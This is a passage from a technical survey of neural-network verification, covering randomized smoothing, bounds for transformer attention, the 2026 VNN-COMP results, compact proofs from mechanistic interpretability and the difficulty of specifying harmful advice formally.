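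The proof bounds how many votes "truck" could lose if an attacker moved the picture, and the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all the classifiers that answer "truck" for 97.7 percent of the original cloud, the most fragile has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path, with "truck" on the near side and another answer beyond it. For 97.7 percent of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be two standard deviations from the original picture, a distance of 0.5. Moving the picture by exactly 0.5 puts it on the boundary and ties the vote, so "truck" still wins after any smaller move.

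This argument holds for every possible function from images to labels, so it needs no bounds for ReLUs, attention or any other operation, and a new design requires no new mathematics. The procedure only has to run the network, so it can be used on a model of any size. Researchers later tried the same idea on prompts for language models.

Cohen and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to ResNet-50, a photograph classifier from 2015, on full-size ImageNet pictures, which no other certified method could handle at the time. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent and a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5. Larger radii required more noise, which reduced both accuracies. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12 percent and ordinary accuracy was 44 percent. They had to train the network on noisy pictures, because a network trained only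 on clean ones may not recognise a truck through the noise.

ResNet-50 was a little over three years old by then. The result does not end verification's lag, because the guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to the vote. The single network used in the vote may still have adversarial examples very close to the photograph, and anyone who wants the guarantee also has to use the vote when running the classifier.

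Each prediction takes more computation because the classifier votes over many noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12 percent of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can also try to force abstentions by altering a picture so that the vote is nearly tied.

Certifying took far more computation. Processing the 100,000 copies of each picture took 110 seconds on one graphics card, and Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, which works out to about 15 hours. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the procedure can't certify a radius beyond about 3.8σ. A million unanimous votes raise that limit only to about 4.3σ.

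The statistical risk is small by comparison. At 0.1 percent per picture, the expected number of false certificates in the sample of 500 is at most one half. An engineer can reduce the risk further by choosing a lower error rate, which hardly changes the certified accuracy.

The type of perturbation is a more serious restriction. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas ε limits each colour value separately. A radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 127 steps. But a full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and if all of them change equally, the same radius allows only a third of a step each. To cover every change of up to eight steps per value, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, R would have to be about 12. Cohen and colleagues proved that normally distributed noise can give guarantees only for the type of perturbation that R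 measures, unless more is known about the network. They hoped that other kinds of noise would work for other types. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several such attempts and a series of negative results.

Later researchers have reduced the computation needed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying CIFAR-10 pictures on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, with 10,000 samples. Others have raised accuracy by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that training the classifier to cope with the cleaned copies improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points at a radius of 0.75 and by 3.8 at a radius of 1. Diffusion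 methods still had the best ImageNet results in a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). That paper's own method certifies fewer pictures but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

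## Verifiers reach the transformer, 2020–2026

CROWN and its successors can bound a ReLU because its input is a single uncertain number. Transformers also multiply one uncertain number by another, and the early methods had no rule for that. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced one in 2020, and Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit them with the first method for verifying transformers. Verification therefore reached the transformer about three years after the design appeared, though the method handled transformers that classify text rather than write it.

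The bounds have improved a good deal since then, but verifiers can still handle only small transformers. Calculations with just two tokens show why.

### What attention computes

For every token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, attention compares its query with the key of each token in turn. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by a constant, which gives that token a score s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the first weight is

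a₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

The result is the average of the tokens' values, using these weights.

When the input may vary, so do the queries, keys and values. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers together twice, first queries by keys to form the scores, then attention weights by values. In an ordinary ReLU network, one factor in every product is a fixed weight.

### Bounding a product

Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a verifier needs a linear lower bound on xy. Neither x + 1 nor y + 1 can be negative, so (x + 1)(y + 1) is at least 0. Multiplying out gives

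xy ≥ −x − y − 1

Shi and colleagues bounded the product xy with planes lying below or above its curved surface. One such lower plane comes from multiplying 1 − x by 1 − y. When x and y are both at most 1, (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ x + y − 1.

Each plane matches the product along two edges of the square of possible inputs but is inaccurate in the middle. At x = y = 0 the product is 0, but both planes give −1. No other plane that stays below the product does better there, because the product is −1 at two opposite corners of the square. The plane must be at −1 or lower at both corners, and therefore also halfway between them.

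The average gap between the product and either plane equals half the width of x's range times half the width of y's. Here it is 1, and halving the width of both ranges would reduce it to a quarter. The loss also grows when the two factors depend on the same input. If x and y both equal t, the product is t², which is never negative, but the first plane becomes −2t − 1, which falls as low as −3. Each score in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is the sum of 64 such products.

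### Softmax and layer normalisation

If two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, the first token's weight ranges from about 0.12, when its score is −1 and the other's is 1, to about 0.88, when the scores are reversed. The second token's weight has the same range.

If both tokens have the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1 whatever the weights are. A verifier that bounds each weight separately adds two numbers between 0.12 and 0.88, so it computes a range of 0.24 to 1.76 for the average. This calculation ignores the fact that one weight can rise only if the other falls. With 32 tokens and the same range of scores, it gives a range of 0.14 to 6.2.

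Layer normalisation causes a similar loss through division. For each token, it subtracts the average of the token's numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and offset, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose a token consists of two numbers, t and −t, with t between 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is t, so the first number always becomes t/t = 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 1/3 to 3. If the standard deviation might be close to zero, the upper bound becomes very large.

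Each of these losses is modest in one small calculation, but a transformer repeats the operations in every layer, and each layer starts from the ranges that the previous one widened.

### From sentences to small pictures

A transformer represents each word or token as a vector, a list of numbers. The usual robustness property for text requires the classifier's answer to stay the same when the vectors of a few chosen words move by up to ε. If a synonym's vector lies within that distance, the certificate also covers replacing the word with the synonym. Nearly all the other vectors within that distance correspond to no word, so most of the verifier's work goes toward inputs that nobody could type.

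In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues followed Shi's verifier with DeepT. It writes each value as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so terms can still cancel when the network adds values. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues, DeepT was notably faster than the earlier method but did not verify more. Both methods are incomplete, and exact verifiers could not yet process transformers the size of BERT, Google's 2018 text model, whose smaller version has 110 million parameters.

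In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed two vision transformers for the annual competition. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One has two layers and cuts a 32-by-32 picture into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and cuts it into 16. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and correctly label about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The team had also replaced layer normalisation with a fixed multiplication and addition, as described earlier.

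For each of 100 pictures per network, a verifier has 100 seconds to prove that changes of one colour step cannot alter the network's answer. The team left out pictures that an attack succeeded on or that a basic method like CROWN could certify. This selection makes the benchmark a good test of better bounds but a poor estimate of how often verification works on an average picture.

### An exact answer for softmax

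In 2026 three groups worked directly on reducing the looseness. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solved the softmax step exactly. Given an interval for each score and a fixed number for each token that represents how the token's value affects the output, the method finds the lowest possible weighted average of these numbers.

Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The average is therefore lowest when the tokens with low values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. With K tokens sorted by value, there are only K + 1 places to divide the two groups, so the verifier can try them all.

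Take values of 2 and 3, with both scores between −1 and 1. There are three candidates:

- Both scores low: the weights are equal and the average is 2.5.
- The score of the token with value 2 high, the other low: the average is 2.12.
- Both scores high: the average is 2.5 again.

The exact minimum is 2.12. Bounding the weights separately gives 0.12 × 2 + 0.12 × 3, or about 0.6.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no sound method can do better given only the values and the score intervals. They tested the bound on small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. On a network that only distinguishes 0 from 1, with each picture cut into 16 patches, CROWN certified 20.3 percent of the correctly classified pictures at ε = 0.03, and 77.8 percent with the exact softmax step. On a similar network with 49 patches, the rate rose from 46.5 to 92.5 percent.

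Telling 0 from 1 is one of the easiest tasks in image classification. When the network had to recognise all ten digits, the certified rate at the same ε rose from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The gains were also smaller when the network had the residual connections and ordinary layers that surround attention in a real transformer. On pictures of clothing at ε = 0.02, the certified rate rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent.

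On synthetic attention problems at ε = 0.02, the certified rate was 18 percent with 4 tokens, 5.3 percent with 8 and 0.7 percent with 16. With 32 tokens or more, the method certified none of the 600 problems. The networks seem to have been more robust than the method could prove. At 32 tokens, the strongest attacks still left the correct answer ahead by 0.07 on average, while the guaranteed lower bound on its lead averaged −0.47. The softmax step was already as tight as score intervals allow, so most of the looseness must have come from the intervals themselves and from how the method combines them with the values.

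### Tighter products

The other two groups worked on the products. Huang, Wei and colleagues noticed that any mixture of Shi's two planes is also a valid bound with the same average gap, and that the right mixture can be much tighter at the inputs that matter. When x and y are the same number t, either plane alone can fall to −3, but an equal mixture of −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1 is −1 everywhere. The verifier tunes the mixture for each property, as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of its lines. In robustness tests, tunable bounds settled 85 percent of the cases existing methods had left open.

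A verifier can also keep both planes and use whichever is larger at each point, since the larger of two lower bounds is always a valid lower bound and at least as good as either. For the square above, it is |x + y| − 1. This bound has a kink, so it no longer fits into a method that works with planes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gets around this by writing the larger of a and b as a + ReLU(b − a), since verifiers have had good ways to bound a ReLU since 2018. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 robustness tasks on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Their bounds were tighter than Shi's on most tasks but took longer to compute.

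Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying attention to softmax, while Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes it to the product of query and key. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query can vary and each token's numbers have their own intervals. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently, even with softmax included.

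Ataei has the stronger theoretical argument. The exact softmax method needs little more than sorting a list, which suggests that softmax is not the source of the hardness. But NP-hardness concerns the worst possible networks. On the two networks that distinguish 0 from 1, a better softmax bound alone certified most of the pictures that CROWN had missed at ε = 0.03, so loose softmax bounds were a large practical problem there. On the ten-digit network, the same change recovered only about 1 percent of the pictures.

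Ataei's own certificate bounds the product and the softmax together. Verifiers that handle one operation at a time add up the worst case of each, even if those cases cannot happen at once, as with the two weights that seemed to add up to 1.76. This resembles the barrier that Salman and colleagues found for ReLUs. The joint certificate avoids some of this looseness, and its error shrinks with the square of the allowed change, while the error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to it. On the attention heads of GPT-2's smallest version, bounded one at a time, Ataei reports bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. The tests varied each head's inputs after layer normalisation, so they do not cover that operation.

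### What the competition tested

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the contest held in Lisbon in July 2026, which had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks in 30 benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks solved in eight of the benchmarks by α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025 and 2026. A task counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues.

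| Networks | Parameters | Free inputs | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Photograph classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Photograph classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
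| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

Verifiers have improved greatly on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark. In 2017 Reluplex needed 50 hours for one property and ran out of time on another. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

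Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty when only a few inputs vary, and the image generators are an example. Each takes five numbers (a distance and four that control the scenery) and produces a picture of a car that far ahead. A second network uses the picture to estimate the distance, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the distance requested. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters, and some versions contain vision transformers.

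With five free inputs, a verifier can divide each input's range into ten parts and examine 100,000 small boxes. Within a box, the factors of each product vary roughly a tenth as much, so the gap in the product bound is roughly a hundredth as large. This approach is infeasible for the small vision transformers, which have 3,072 inputs. Even if the verifier cut each range only once, the number of boxes would have 925 digits.

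VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 tasks in both years. VGG16 consists of operations that verifiers handle well, and its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values. The vision transformers combine attention with thousands of inputs that can vary, and their designers had removed the easy tasks. The two solved rates therefore show that size was not the main obstacle, but they do not measure how much harder attention is to verify.

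The sentence classifiers come closest to language of anything in the table. They flag users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, or who ask for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the classifier is a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs that takes 30 numbers as input. The verifier examines only the classifier. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing their vectors. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. A refutation shows that some vector in the box gets the wrong label, but that vector need not correspond to any real sentence.

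### A perfect score on the vision transformers

In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, did far better than α,β-CROWN on the vision transformers, reporting proofs for all 200 tasks. If that result is right, ACT made more progress on transformers in one year than the field had made since 2023.

ACT's result on this benchmark is open to doubt. The benchmark contains almost no pictures with known adversarial examples, so other verifiers were unlikely to have a counterexample if ACT wrongly declared a property proved. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. Elsewhere in the main track, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, whose networks use simpler operations, ACT solved 24.5 percent of the tasks and α,β-CROWN solved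 80 percent. ACT compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which would catch some errors but cannot rule them all out.

Something similar happened in 2025. NNV came first on the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes by reporting 190 proofs in 200 tasks. When the organisers rescored the contest with a small allowance for rounding in the counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell to zero. Because ACT's proofs have not been independently checked, 61.5 percent is the safer figure for 2026.

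By that figure, verification of vision transformers did not improve in a year. The three tools that attempted these tasks in both years, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, all solved slightly fewer in 2026 than the year before. The organisers would like every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would settle cases like ACT's.

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new tool. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to write the software. Vibecheck solved 3,108 tasks in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, so its success shows that building a strong verifier now takes much less work. It did no better than α,β-CROWN on the vision transformers,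 where it solved 55.5 percent of the tasks.

Another newcomer, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It searched for a counterexample and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 1,551 tasks, about half as many as the winner, using methods that were all available by 2021.

### Splitting the work across processors

Larger networks also need more memory than one processor has. Companies that train large models spread them over many processors, and in June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried using two of the same techniques for verification.

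The first technique, tensor parallelism, splits the weights and the calculation across processors. On a network with one very wide layer, it cut the peak memory on each of two processors from 26.8 gigabytes to 13.5. In deeper networks, the processors would have had to exchange data constantly to compute CROWN's bounds for the inner layers, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there instead. This caused the errors of several hundred described in the previous section.

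The second technique divides only the storage. Each processor keeps a share of every layer's weights, collects the rest just before it needs them and discards them afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Memory use before the calculation started fell by 80 to 90 percent, but the peak during the calculation fell by only 34 to 39 percent.

A simple formula explains the difference. Take a network with d layers, each with h inputs and h outputs, so that each layer's weights fill a matrix of h² numbers. CROWN also needs some number C of equally large matrices to describe its bounds. On one processor, the peak is about

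(d + C) · h²

With the weights stored across P processors, the peak on each is about

(d/P + 1 + C) · h²

The 1 is the layer in use, which each processor has to hold in full. More processors shrink only the first term. With four layers and C = 2, the peak falls from 6h² to 5h² on two processors, and it can never fall below 3h². (Measured savings were larger than the formula predicts, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin put down to overheads it leaves out.)

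Once the verifier starts splitting into cases, the slopes it stores for each open case fill the memory and become a bigger problem than either term. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the second technique to complete a proof for the larger of the two networks that classify photographs into 100 classes. That network's weights take up only about 15 megabytes, and moving them elsewhere does not reduce the memory the slopes use.

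For a language model, storing the weights would be easier than propagating bounds through the network. About thirty of the 48-gigabyte processors used in these experiments could hold the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But verification would also require propagating bounds through dozens of attention layers on inputs of up to a million tokens, and the exact softmax method could not certify any of the synthetic problems with 32 tokens.

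## Proofs that use knowledge of how a model works, 2024–2026

The proof of Floyd's summing loop was short because the programmer knew why the loop worked. The verifiers described so far use no such knowledge of a network. Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to supply it by reverse-engineering the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. Once the algorithm is known, a proof only has to show that the weights follow it closely enough, which may take far fewer steps than checking every case.

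### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention calculation, no ReLUs and about 8,300 parameters, so it was smaller than one of the aircraft networks. The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

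The aim was to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Such a limit would matter more to a user than local robustness, and it can be stated here because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations it takes.

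Examining the weights showed that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of order, and copy whatever they attend to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 33, 47, the 50 therefore gets about 40 times as much weight as the 47, and the output is mostly a copy of 50.

A much shorter proof relies on two facts. The first is that attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 33 can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (whose query sets the attention weights) and one other. The second is that order has little effect on these networks' output, so the proof can assume the worst order without weakening its guarantee much.

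Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three. The model reliably gives more attention to larger numbers, so a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
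| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

All four proofs are valid, and the shorter ones simply prove less. (The last two differ more in how their length would grow with a larger network than in their length here.)

The saving grows quickly with the size of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The second proof in the table took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

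These proofs are also easy to update after retraining. Gross and colleagues proved once that their calculation gives a valid lower limit for any weights, so a computer only had to repeat the calculation for each of the 151 networks. A retrained network would need another run, and the result would be useful as long as the network had learned the same method.

### Why small errors add up

The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Each consists of a simple main part, which produces the preference for larger numbers, and a remainder that looks like random noise. The proof has to bound the combined effect of the four remainders.

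In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying out the remainder matrices shows that they can shift one score relative to another by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one shifts its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainders are harmless. But this multiplication is the slow step that a shorter proof has to avoid.

The proof can instead measure the size of each remainder and multiply the four sizes, but it then has to assume that the remainders reinforce one another as much as possible. The bound is 43 with one standard measure of size and 2,732 with another that takes less computation, although the whole range from 0 to 63 spans only about 440. A more careful inequality lowers the bound to 5.7 if the proof multiplies some of the matrices, and to 97 if it multiplies none. Networks had an average guaranteed accuracy of 67.5 percent when the proof multiplied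 some matrices and 31.6 percent when it multiplied none. The version that multiplies none works only when the largest number is well ahead of the others.

Intervals lose precision for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the noise fails to build up. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones. Arguments about typical errors would not give a certificate in the sense used here.

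### Other tasks and a larger model

The next step was to add ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what went into its ReLU layer and what came out, but had confirmed that description only by running the network on all 3,481 input pairs.

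Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate integrals. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral equals

⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The cosine is at its highest when c is the correct answer. Standard methods for bounding the error of such a sum then gave a useful limit on the layer's error, in time proportional to its number of weights. The limit applies to the layer and is not a guarantee of the network's accuracy.

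In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to judge between conflicting accounts that two other groups had published of how certain networks work. These networks take two rearrangements of five objects and work out the result of doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier that takes a network and an account of how it works, and returns a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The limit holds even if the account is wrong, though a wrong account can make the limit lower.

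The two earlier accounts gave no useful limit. A new account that combined parts of both guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, and did so three times as fast as running every input. The guarantee was lower for the rest, so even on a toy task one explanation did not fit every training run equally well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means.

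In all this work, people had to study one type of network and write the argument by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) attempts to automate the process on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the model's internal values across all layers at once as combinations of a limited set of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof.

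The recipe tracks how far the description is from the real values. If the error going into a layer is at most ε, and the layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, then the error coming out is at most

K · ε + t

where t is the new error that the layer's own description adds. The old error is multiplied again at every layer, so the bound soon becomes useless. The method gave meaningful bounds for single ReLU-type layers but none for the whole model. The descriptions also got worse with depth. Replacing a layer's real values with the crosscoder's version preserved over 90 percent of the layer's contribution to performance in the first layer, but only 13 percent in the last.

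### Attention in BERT-tiny and GPT-2

In September 2026 a group at the Technical University of Munich, unconnected with the CROWN paper, reported certificates for much larger models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did not try to prove that a model performs its task. They asked whether the attention patterns that interpretability researchers observe on one input persist when the vectors of all its tokens move slightly. They certify three properties:

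- The token that receives the most attention stays the same.
- A chosen token or group of tokens keeps at least a set share of the attention, usually 20 percent.
- The entropy of the attention weights, which is low when attention concentrates on one token and high when it is spread evenly, stays within a computed range.

The table gives results for the first two. The attacks column shows how often neither random sampling nor a targeted search found a change that altered the top token.

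| Model and layer | Largest change | Top token certified | Top token survived attacks | Share certified | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 (124 million), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 95.4% | about 5 s |
| GPT-2 (124 million), second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 55.6% | 22 s or more |
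| GPT-2 medium (355 million), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 46.9% | about 2,700 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 13.5% | not given |

The main results list 22 seconds per input for the second layer of GPT-2, the smaller model, but the times in the detailed account add up to about 220. The rates for GPT-2 come from five inputs of eight tokens each, and those for GPT-2 medium from three. The entropy ranges were loose in the second layer. For GPT-2, they averaged 0.40 at a change of 0.001, while attacks moved the entropy by only about 0.03. For GPT-2 medium, they averaged 0.81 at a change of 0.0005, while attacks moved it by only about 0.02.

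The certificates for BERT-tiny allow changes of only 0.001 to 0.002, too small to cover replacing even one token with another. The two closest tokens in its vocabulary are 0.030 apart, so the allowed change is 3 to 7 percent of that distance. For a typical token, it is 1 to 2 percent of the distance to its nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for BERT-tiny.

The method can still reveal something about a mechanism. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (separate attention calculations) in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, and with changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified the top token on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other.

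Results beyond the first layer depend on an estimate. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for its error. A sound allowance has to cover the largest error anywhere in the region, but Zhang and colleagues base theirs on the largest variation they find in a sample of 30 points. For GPT-2, the points lie in a space of 6,144 dimensions.

Their end-to-end results depend on the same kind of sampling, with safety factors of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. They report that with changes of up to 0.002, BERT-tiny's classification of a text as positive or negative stays the same for 95 percent of inputs, and GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same for 40 percent. GPT-2's safety factor was also 1.5 until attacks showed that two certificates were false. After the increase to 2, the attacks found no more false certificates among the end-to-end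 results.

Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound, but multiplying a sampled maximum by a safety factor cannot guarantee soundness. Unlike randomized smoothing, which also relies on samples, this method has no stated probability of error. The results beyond the first layer are better described as careful tests.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a guaranteed allowance is always available as a fallback. On a small test network, it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one. This gap doesn't show that the sampled allowance is safe, because a number far below a guaranteed upper limit may also be below the true error. Using the guaranteed allowance would make the results sound, but most of the certificates would probably be lost.

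Some of the published figures conflict even where the method uses no sampled allowance. In GPT-2's first layer, with changes of up to 0.001, the method certified the attention share in 95.4 percent of 480 cases, but the property survived attacks in only 89.0 percent. With changes of up to 0.005, the figures are 85.4 and 44.8 percent. Unless the two percentages measure different things, about 30 certificates are false in the first test and about 195 in the second. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the attacks break the property in cases their method had certified, but this would mean that those certificates are false.

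The first-layer results for the top token are better supported, because they use closed-form bounds and the attacks do not contradict them. But they cover only one layer's attention and do not end the lag in verifying GPT-2's output that began in 2019.

### Proving that an edit worked

Interpretability researchers also edit networks, for instance by disabling the neurons that seem to produce an unwanted skill, and then test whether the skill is gone. In October 2026, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha proved in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that, for some small networks, an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region. They used an exact solver where they could, and used bound propagation for a small transformer with softmax and layer normalisation.

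They also proved that no finite set of tests can establish removal if the tester sees only the network's outputs and chooses the tests by a fixed rule. Consider

ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 · ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)

This function is zero except within a distance w of c, where it forms a spike of height w. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps that could hide such a spike. In a network that Uddin and colleagues built this way, the edit passed 40,401 tests on a grid, but the solver then found an input on which the skill survived. Ordinary training also occasionally produced networks, with four or five inputs, in which the skill survived on inputs that the tests missed.

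The proofs need an exact definition of the skill, which Uddin and colleagues concede that real-world harms may not have.

### Better explanations or better solvers

For proofs about a whole task, understanding the network has mattered more than solving power. Wu and colleagues' guarantees improved because they had a better explanation of the same kind of network. Gross and colleagues argue that compact proofs are hard to write because networks are hard to understand. The crosscoder results are consistent with this, since a description that preserves 13 percent of the last layer's contribution can hardly support a proof about the model's output. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 85,000 times as many parameters as the model in the crosscoder results.

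The Munich results depend much less on interpretability. Interpretability research suggested which properties to certify, but the method doesn't require an explanation of why a head attends to a particular token. Most of its progress on GPT-2 came from a better technique for carrying bounds between layers. An older technique certified the top token in none of the second-layer cases, while the new one certified it in 47.9 percent. But the new technique needed the sampled error estimate, so a more powerful way to compute a guaranteed allowance would help directly.

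Compact proofs also need better bounding methods. Gross and colleagues already knew the algorithm their networks used, but the noise still weakened the bounds from the shortest proofs. A better inequality recovered much of the loss. If the noise has no short explanation, more interpretability research will not recover the rest.

Changing the networks might help more. Among the 151 networks trained to find the largest number, those whose attention scores most closely followed the simple pattern tended to get stronger guarantees from proofs of the same length. Training could encourage such patterns, much as certified training encourages tight intervals, though it might similarly reduce accuracy.

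## What could be certified about a model that writes and acts

Even if a verifier could instantly settle any question about a language model of any size, an engineer would still have to state the question as a set of allowed inputs X and a condition ψ on the output. Many users would like a proof that a model does not give harmful advice, but nobody knows how to define X or ψ for that.

### Writing down "does not give harmful advice"

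The obvious choice for X is every prompt the model can accept, a finite set that a verifier could check in full with unlimited computation. But people disagree about what a model should do with some of these prompts, such as a request to translate a dangerous recipe or a question from a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose. Restricting X to the prompts people actually send doesn't help, because no formula describes them and attackers deliberately write unusual ones.

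A language model also chooses its words at random, using softmax to turn the scores for the next token into probabilities. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing, including the most harmful one. A model that draws from these probabilities without a cut-off can't be guaranteed never to give harmful advice, so the certified property has to be a limit on the probability of harmful advice. With a limit of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still give harmful advice 100 times a day.

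The condition ψ is harder still. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They instead use a checker, which may be a search for forbidden strings, a program that scans code for known flaws, or another neural network. A proof then shows only that the model's answers satisfy the checker, and a neural network used as a checker can have its own adversarial examples.

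A checker that is given only the answer will sometimes misjudge whether it is harmful, because that depends on who reads it. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for most adults with a headache, but dangerous for someone already taking another medicine with the same ingredient.

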